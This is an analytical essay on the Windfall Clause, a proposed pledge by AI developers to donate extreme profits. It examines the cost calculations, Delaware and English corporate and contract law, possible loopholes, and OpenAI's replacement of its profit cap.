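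The formula understates the cost of the promise. It multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay, but discounting at 10% normally means dividing by 1.1, or multiplying by about 0.909. The difference compounds over 41 years. At a 10% rate, a dollar a year forever, starting at once, is worth $11, so the standard calculation is $488.12 billion × 11 ÷ 1.1⁴¹, or about $108 billion. The rate may also be too high, because the payments are in 2010 dollars, with inflation taken out, while a company's cost of capital normally includes expected inflation. A rate of 8% would be closer to consistent.

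| Assumptions | Cost if the windfall is certain | Chance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula, payments from 2060 | $64.9 billion | 1% | $649 million |
| Standard discounting at 10%, payments from 2060 | $108 billion | 1% | $1.08 billion |
| Standard discounting at 8%, payments from 2060 | $281 billion | 1% | $2.8 billion |
| Standard discounting at 10%, payments start in ten years | $2.07 trillion | 10% | $207 billion |
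| The same, with payments scaled to 2025 GWP | $904 billion | 10% | $90 billion |

Another error makes the promise look too expensive. O'Keefe and colleagues compare $649 million, their estimate of its cost for all time, with what one company gave in a single year: the $414 million (also in 2010 dollars) given by the drugmaker Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015. They conclude that the Clause would cost about 60% more than leading corporate philanthropy. Even the corrected $1.08 billion is equivalent to giving about $98 million a year from now on, less than a quarter of what Gilead gave that year.

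These corrections affect the expected cost much less than the probability and timing of a windfall do. A company with a 10% chance of owing the same sum in ten years faces an expected cost of $207 billion. The world economy will probably be far smaller in ten years than the $268 trillion forecast for 2060, so the last row of the table scales the payment down to $213 billion a year. The expected cost is still $90 billion, and no court has called a gift anywhere near that size reasonable.

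The low probability of a windfall also supports the Clause's legality less for some companies than for others. It reduces the expected cost in dollars, but it reduces the expected windfall in the same proportion, so in the $5 trillion example the expected cost is 9.8% of the expected windfall whatever the probability. For a company with a large existing business, a 1% chance of a windfall is a small part of its value, and a tenth of that is negligible. But investors in a start-up may be paying almost entirely for the chance of a windfall, and its directors would be giving away nearly a tenth of what those investors bought. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that companies with better prospects might promise a smaller share, which would help with this problem.

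### What the company gets in return

If the trigger is so unlikely that the promise costs almost nothing, employees and governments may give the company almost nothing in return. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that goodwill can begin on the day of signing, while payments may be decades away, so the benefit has a higher present value than a cost of the same size. That is correct, but it only helps if the promise earns goodwill in the first place.

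The evidence that the Clause would lower a company's wage costs is indirect. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study finding that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. They also point to protests by Google and Microsoft staff over how their employers used AI, which suggest that scarce engineers care about their employers' social responsibility. The wage figure is a correlation, and it reflects a company's whole reputation rather than one promise that may never take effect. Still, the Clause would need only a tiny part of that effect to pay for itself. A company with a $10 billion payroll would recover $98 million a year if its wages fell by about 1%.

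The political risk argument is that governments are less likely to seize or heavily tax a company that has already agreed to share its windfall. The closest historical example, Union Minière, is discouraging. The company made so much money from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare, but the governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. O'Keefe has said the effort probably did not turn out well for the company.

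This uncertainty is a bigger problem for a board deciding whether to sign than for a court reviewing the decision. Under the business judgment rule, courts ask whether directors rationally believed the promise would help the company, and they have accepted vaguer benefits than easier hiring. The directors' forecasts are more likely to cause legal trouble. O'Keefe and colleagues reason that a company should be less willing to sign as its chance of a windfall rises, so signing is evidence that it does not expect one soon. A company that tells investors it will soon earn trillions can't easily tell a judge that it put the chance of a windfall at 1%.

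*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) finds a benefit that does not depend on goodwill. It adapts an existing model of a race to build transformative AI. In the model, each firm can move faster by cutting safety, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster that leaves every firm with nothing. The more a firm fears losing to a rival, the more risk it takes. If the winner must give its profits to causes the losers also value, losing is less bad for them, so every firm can be more careful.

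In the standard case of two firms, each regards a rival's victory as half as bad as disaster. The model then gives about a 23% chance of disaster without a Clause. A promise to donate the entire windfall removes that risk, and both firms gain from it as long as they regard the donation as no more than about 40% as bad as disaster. Firms gain more from joining the Clause when the race is more dangerous.

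The model assumes that the Clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This answers O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that investors would move their money to companies that had not signed, but getting every competitor to agree would be hard. The result also depends on firms caring where the money goes. If a firm cared only about its own profit, it would value a donated dollar no more than a dollar lost in a disaster, and the equations would show no gain in safety from the Clause, only a cost. Delaware directors who relied on the model would therefore have to explain how avoiding disaster helps their own company, since *McRitchie* treats shareholders as investors in that company alone.

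### How unlikely a windfall is now

Saudi Aramco was the only company O'Keefe and colleagues found whose 2018 profits passed 0.1% of GWP, the point where payments begin. It earned about $111 billion, or 0.13% of GWP. Apple came second with $59.5 billion, or 0.07%. These figures are profits after tax. The windfall function is based on profits before tax, but Apple was below the threshold on that measure too.

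Several technology companies have since crossed the threshold, which is about $117 billion with world output at roughly $117 trillion. Alphabet earned $132.2 billion after tax in 2025, according to Verdict, a business news site, so its pre-tax profit was higher. Nvidia had operating income of $130.4 billion and net income of $120.1 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In their 2025 fiscal years, Microsoft earned about $124 billion before tax and Apple about $133 billion.

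If Alphabet had signed the illustrative Clause, it would already owe at least $150 million a year, because the function counts all profits, including those from search advertising. That is about 0.1% of its profit, well within normal corporate giving. These small payments might strengthen the case for signing, because a promise that already costs money is more likely to impress employees and governments.

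The 1% level, about $1.17 trillion, is still far away. In 2018 Apple would have needed about 14 times its after-tax profit to reach it, and Alphabet would now need about nine times its own. But Nvidia's operating income grew 60% in its last fiscal year, and at that pace it would pass $1.17 trillion within five years. Few companies grow so fast for so long, but Nvidia's directors could not simply assume that the chance of reaching the 1% level is negligible.

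Even a small chance of a windfall makes the promise expensive if the windfall could come soon. In the last row of the cost table, each percentage point of probability adds about $9 billion to the expected cost. If a court treated that cost as a gift made in the year of signing, 10% of Alphabet's 2025 net income would cover only about a 1.5% chance of a windfall. If the court compared the cost with the windfall profits instead, the promise would stay just under 10% of those profits at any probability. *Kahn* left open which measure a judge should use. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing could breach directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent.

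## Whether the promise would hold when the profits arrive

A.P. Smith's directors decided to give Princeton a fixed sum and could have paid it the same week. Payment under a Windfall Clause might fall due decades after signing, under directors who had no part in the decision. Those directors might want to pay but face a shareholder's lawsuit, or they might want to avoid paying. The New Jersey court had no reason to consider either situation.

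### Making the promise binding

American courts do not usually enforce a promise to make a gift, because the recipient gives no consideration, meaning something in exchange for the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore have the distributor promise something in return, such as publicizing the signatory's philanthropy or setting up charitable programs. That promise can be worth far less than the payment, because courts do not normally ask whether the two sides exchanged equal value.

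If a court found no bargain, the distributor could rely on promissory estoppel, which makes a promise binding if the other side predictably acted on it and only enforcement would avoid injustice. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, a charity need not prove that it acted on a pledge. In one of the Restatement's examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five yearly installments and dies after paying two, and the estate owes the rest.

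California and New York still require the charity or someone else to have acted on the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up a distributor, or persuading other companies to sign, would be enough. But they cite no Delaware decision on charitable pledges, and the Restatement lets courts limit an award to what the charity spent in reliance. Against that limit, they cite cases in which courts enforced the whole promise, including a 1902 California case about a promise of $2,000 to a company that had spent about $1,500. A distributor that had spent $5 million on staff and offices and claimed $488 billion would be asking for almost 100,000 times what it spent. A real promise in return would be an easy way to avoid that argument.

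### Lawful to sign, unlawful to pay?

In a footnote, O'Keefe and colleagues consider whether directors could lawfully promise a payment that would be unlawful to make. Signing may be lawful because the expected cost is small, yet a payment of hundreds of billions of dollars could look like an unreasonable gift when it falls due. They see two possible answers: either directors can never lawfully sign a contract that could one day require a breach of duty, or the payment is lawful because it carries out a decision that was reasonable when the board made it. They choose the second, since boards constantly act on expected value and some of their decisions turn out badly.

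An oil producer that has sold next year's output at $60 a barrel must deliver it even if the price reaches $100. The company owes the oil and would owe damages if it refused, so its directors are not giving away $40 a barrel by delivering it. Money due under a valid Windfall Clause is likewise a debt, so the limit on the size of gifts should apply only to the decision to sign.

But Delaware courts sometimes release a company from a contract that restricts its directors' decisions. In *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998), a board facing a hostile bid adopted a poison pill that newly elected directors could not remove for six months if they wanted to sell to the bidder. The Supreme Court of Delaware struck down the restriction because it took away part of the new board's power to manage the company. In *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003), a board had agreed to a merger with no right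 to back out, and two shareholders with a majority of the votes had agreed to vote for it. When a better offer came, the court held, three to two, that the company could not bind itself so completely.

*Omnicare* is harder to reconcile with the footnote, because the majority assumed without deciding that the board's choice of the original merger was a proper business judgment, and still refused to enforce the contract. But both cases concerned the sale of the company, where directors have a continuing duty to advise or protect shareholders. A Windfall Clause commits the company to paying money and leaves later directors free to run the business.

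*Grimes v. Donald* (1996) is a closer comparison. A chief executive's contract entitled him to a very large payment if the board interfered unreasonably with his management. A shareholder argued that the prospect of this payment would stop the directors from doing their job. The Supreme Court of Delaware rejected the claim, reasoning that every business decision limits later ones. For example, a company that decides to make bricks has less freedom to make bottles. A promise of up to half of each extra dollar of profit is the same kind of constraint, though far larger than any severance package.

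### The Moelis litigation

A recent dispute over an investment bank, Moelis & Company, was about how far a contract can restrict a board. The day before its shares began trading in 2014, the company signed an agreement with an entity controlled by its founder, Kenneth Moelis. Under the agreement, the board needed the entity's consent for 18 kinds of decision, including adopting the annual budget and borrowing more than $20 million. A pension fund that held shares sued in 2023.

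In 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down much of the agreement under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which puts the board in charge of the business. The court reasoned that the section constrains internal governance arrangements but not external commercial agreements. A promise to pay an outside charity looks external, although a gift is not obviously commercial. The answer would be less clear if the distributor could veto sales of the signatory's technology or held shares in the signatory, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest it might.

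The legislature responded within months. Section 122(18), in force since August 1, 2024, lets a company give stockholders this kind of control by contract if the terms would be lawful in its charter. The Delaware Code limits the new power to contracts with current or prospective stockholders "in its or their capacity as such." A distributor that is neither therefore can't use it. One that held shares could use it to obtain a veto, but would struggle to argue that it was receiving charitable payments as a stockholder.

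The amendment did not apply to pending cases (DLA Piper, 2026), so the appeal went ahead. On January 20, 2026, the Supreme Court of Delaware unanimously reversed the Court of Chancery because the pension fund had sued too late. It did not decide whether the agreement was valid, so it neither approved nor rejected the Court of Chancery's test.

### Late challenges by shareholders

The ruling on timing matters more to a Windfall Clause. Under the doctrine of laches, a court of equity may refuse a claim brought after unreasonable delay. Delaware judges normally apply the three-year limit for comparable claims at law to claims for breach of fiduciary duty, and the time runs from the wrongful act.

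A shareholder might try to avoid the three-year limit on suing by arguing that each payment is a new wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues answer with *Kahn v. Seaboard* (1993). Seaboard signed a ten-year charter of seven ships in 1986, and a shareholder sued in 1990, alleging self-dealing. The Court of Chancery held that any wrong had occurred in 1986 and that, unless a court canceled the contract, the payments under it were "legal obligations, not wrongs." O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that shareholders would have three years from the signing of a Windfall Clause to challenge it.

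Writing for the Supreme Court in *Moelis & Company v. West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*, Traynor (2026) took the same view. The only wrong the pension fund alleged was the signing of the agreement in 2014, and the fund could have sued for complete relief then. The agreement's later effects did not restart the time limit for suing. The decision is much stronger authority than O'Keefe and colleagues had in 2020.

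Laches would not block every late challenge, because it applies only to voidable acts, meaning those the company could lawfully have done but did in the wrong way. An act that no company could lawfully do is void, and shareholders can challenge it at any time. In *Michelson v. Duncan*, a 1979 case on shareholder votes, the court grouped gifts and waste of corporate assets with void acts, so a late challenger would call the Clause a gift. The company could reply that Delaware law expressly allows charitable gifts, and that a suitable charter could have required the payments. That reply would probably succeed, unless the promise was so large that a court regarded it as waste.

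The other gap is that shareholders may still be able to challenge how the Clause operates in particular circumstances. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) points out that the court left room for these "as-applied" challenges after the time for attacking an agreement as a whole has passed. A shareholder might argue, for example, that a payment in a certain year would leave the company unable to pay its other debts. No court has yet said how far this exception goes.

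A signatory should also disclose the Clause prominently when it signs. Moelis had described its agreement in the prospectus for its share offering and in every annual report afterward, so the pension fund could not claim that it didn't know about the agreement.

### Blocking a payment

A shareholder who gets past laches and asks the Court of Chancery for a permanent injunction against a payment must prove the underlying claim, show irreparable harm, and persuade the judge that fairness favors an injunction. Losing money is not normally irreparable harm, because a court can order compensation. But a Delaware court said in 1964 that courts of equity will stop a threatened breach of fiduciary duty, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might satisfy the requirement. They rely instead on fairness, arguing that a court would not take contractual rights away from an innocent outsider.

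Their best example is *In re El Paso Corp. Shareholder Litigation* (2012). El Paso, a pipeline company, had agreed to merge with Kinder Morgan. The judge thought the objecting shareholders would probably prove their case and would suffer irreparable harm, but he refused to grant an injunction because it would have released El Paso from parts of the deal while holding Kinder Morgan to the rest. The court in the 1985 takeover fight over Revlon did block a favored bidder's contractual rights, but that bidder had helped the board shut out a rival.

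O'Keefe and colleagues overstate their case when they say a Delaware court "will not" stop payment under a binding Clause. Kinder Morgan was paying billions of dollars for El Paso, while a distributor would have given almost nothing in return for the Clause's payments. Courts of equity have traditionally protected people who buy in good faith more readily than people who receive gifts. One of the report's authorities, a 1986 case about the sale of MGM Grand Hotels, refers to the deference courts give to good-faith purchasers who did not know of a breach of trust. A distributor that had debated the Clause's legality before signing could hardly claim that the objection surprised it. However, judges may also weigh harm to the public, and the people who would benefit from a windfall would have a great deal to lose.

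### Bridge on damages in England

All of this assumes that the company wants to pay. John Bridge, then a law student, studied what would happen under English law if it did not. He found no obstacle in directors' duties. *England & Wales & Windfalls* explains that English courts ask whether directors honestly believed a decision would promote the company's success, and overrule them only for bad faith or for a choice no reasonable director could have made. A company can also bind itself to make a gift, even if it receives nothing in return, by signing a deed, a formal written document.

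The difficulty is what a court would order after a breach, which Bridge discusses separately in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. If the company had already earned windfall profits, the overdue payments would be fairly easy to calculate. But a company is more likely to break the promise earlier, for instance by selling its technology just before it becomes enormously profitable. The distributor would then have lost a chance of future payments, and a judge would have to estimate what that chance was worth.

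English courts compensate only for losses that were "not unlikely" when the parties signed, and they ignore a chance that amounts to "remote speculation." The distributor would have to prove that a windfall was a realistic prospect, probably using technical records held by the company. The low probability that makes the Clause lawful to sign would also keep the damages low. If a board had justified signing by putting the chance of a windfall at 1%, that estimate would be its successors' best argument against paying much compensation.

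A company could save money by breaking the promise. Suppose it expects to owe $100 billion and thinks the distributor has a 30% chance of recovering it all. Keeping the promise costs $100 billion, while breaking it costs $30 billion on average, plus legal fees. Bridge acknowledges that this comparison leaves out the company's reputation and the views of its staff.

A judge could instead order specific performance, which would make the company do what it promised. English courts may refuse if damages are an adequate remedy, and they probably are when the promise is to pay money. Courts also refuse if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise (no "consideration"), even if the promise was made by deed, or if the order would make the company break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. Bridge proposes several fixes, but most have serious weaknesses.

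| Proposed term | Purpose | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of experts values the lost chance | Avoids judges who are too skeptical about AI | The company will want skeptics on the panel, and knows more than they do |
| Both sides agree that a windfall is not "remote speculation" | Stops the company from denying it later | A court may treat the term as a penalty and strike it out |
| The distributor gives something in return | Keeps specific performance available | Does not help against a good-faith buyer |
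| The contract names specific performance as the main remedy | Encourages a judge to order it | Probably does not bind the court |
| The company promises a unique class of shares instead of cash | Makes damages look inadequate | Shareholders may have to approve the new class |

Bridge thinks a court would probably refuse to enforce the agreement about remote speculation. In Delaware, that term would also weaken the directors' defense of their decision to sign.

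English judges have also been reluctant to read broad duties of good faith into contracts, whereas American law implies such a duty in every contract. Bridge therefore advises companies outside England not to choose English law for a Windfall Clause, and English companies to look for a better alternative. But the rules on damages are broadly similar across common-law countries, so choosing Delaware law would not remove the problem.

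### Ways around the Clause

A company that owed trillions would have good reason to look for loopholes. In a 2020 critique that O'Keefe later posted as *Jan Leike on the windfall clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike wrote that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause. That figure is too high for the illustrative windfall function, under which the company would owe about $2 trillion at the current GWP. But even a small fraction of $2 trillion would pay for more lawyers than any charity could afford.

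The simplest way to avoid the promise would be to move the AI business into a related company that had not signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the parent company sign and that the profits of all its subsidiaries count, wherever they earn them. Shifting assets to avoid a debt can also violate fraudulent transfer law and the duty of good faith.

Dividends are less of a threat. The Clause counts profits before dividends, so paying dividends does not reduce the amount owed, though it could leave the company without the cash to pay it. Delaware companies normally pay dividends out of what remains after their liabilities, and those liabilities would include money due to the distributor. A narrow exception allows dividends from recent profits even when nothing remains. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the Clause bar the company from using this exception until it has paid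 the distributor.

Selling the technology is much harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that shareholders would not benefit from a sale, because the price would count as profit. If the Clause took two-thirds of the proceeds either way, shareholders would gain nothing by selling for less than the technology was worth to the company. This argument holds only if the price reflects the coming windfall. Before most people understood the value of a promising system, a company with no other profits could sell it for $100 billion and owe nothing under the illustrative function.

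Bridge describes a version in which the company's own shareholders keep the upside. The company transfers the business to a second company in exchange for shares, then hands those shares to its shareholders, who still own the technology but through a company that never signed the clause. To undo the transfer, the distributor would have to prove both the value of the business and the buyer's bad faith. Bridge suggests requiring the signatory to give notice before it transfers important technology, so that the distributor has time to go to court. That would help, but someone would still have to recognize which technology was important.

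A signatory with windfall profits might be powerful enough to manipulate courts or lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees and share any AI that would give it an advantage in litigation. They do not claim these measures would be enough.

### OpenAI's profit cap

O'Keefe and colleagues cited one precedent from an AI company. In 2019 OpenAI created a partnership to raise money and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and profits beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the partnership. Like a Windfall Clause, the arrangement would have cost investors nothing unless the company did extraordinarily well.

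OpenAI's cap on investor returns ended before any investor reached it. In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the cap had made sense when a single developer might dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. OpenAI restructured that October and replaced the cap with ordinary shares. According to its announcement, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. The foundation also got a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

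The foundation gained a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion, whereas profits under the old arrangement might never have exceeded the investors' caps. But it gave up most of its claim to an extreme windfall. Once investors had reached their caps, every further dollar would have gone to the nonprofit. With a 26% stake, it now gets about 26 cents of each dollar paid to shareholders, not counting its warrant or any dilution from later share issues.

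OpenAI could remove the cap without a loophole because the parties to a contract can agree to change it. The nonprofit had the claim to the excess profits and controlled the company that would have owed them, and its board accepted the exchange. Investors had no reason to object to losing a limit on their own returns. The public had no right to enforce the cap, and the former employees and outside experts who wrote letters opposing the restructuring had no authority to decide the matter.

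The officials with clear authority to object were the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because they supervise charitable assets. Both negotiated conditions under which the foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security questions. Delaware's attorney general then issued a statement of no objection, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Neither attorney general required OpenAI to keep the cap.

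A Windfall Clause would face the same risk if the signatory controlled or influenced the distributor. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a possible safeguard from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, who noted that usually only attorneys general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and that they have little incentive to do so. Manne proposed that the charity give an outside party a contractual right to monitor and sue its managers. Such a party could challenge a distributor that gave up its claim for too little, if the contract allowed it and the signatory did not choose that party.

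No AI developer is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause as of December 2026. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*, a reference entry last edited in May 2025, still calls it a "proposed mechanism." O'Keefe and colleagues described the project as time-sensitive in 2020.
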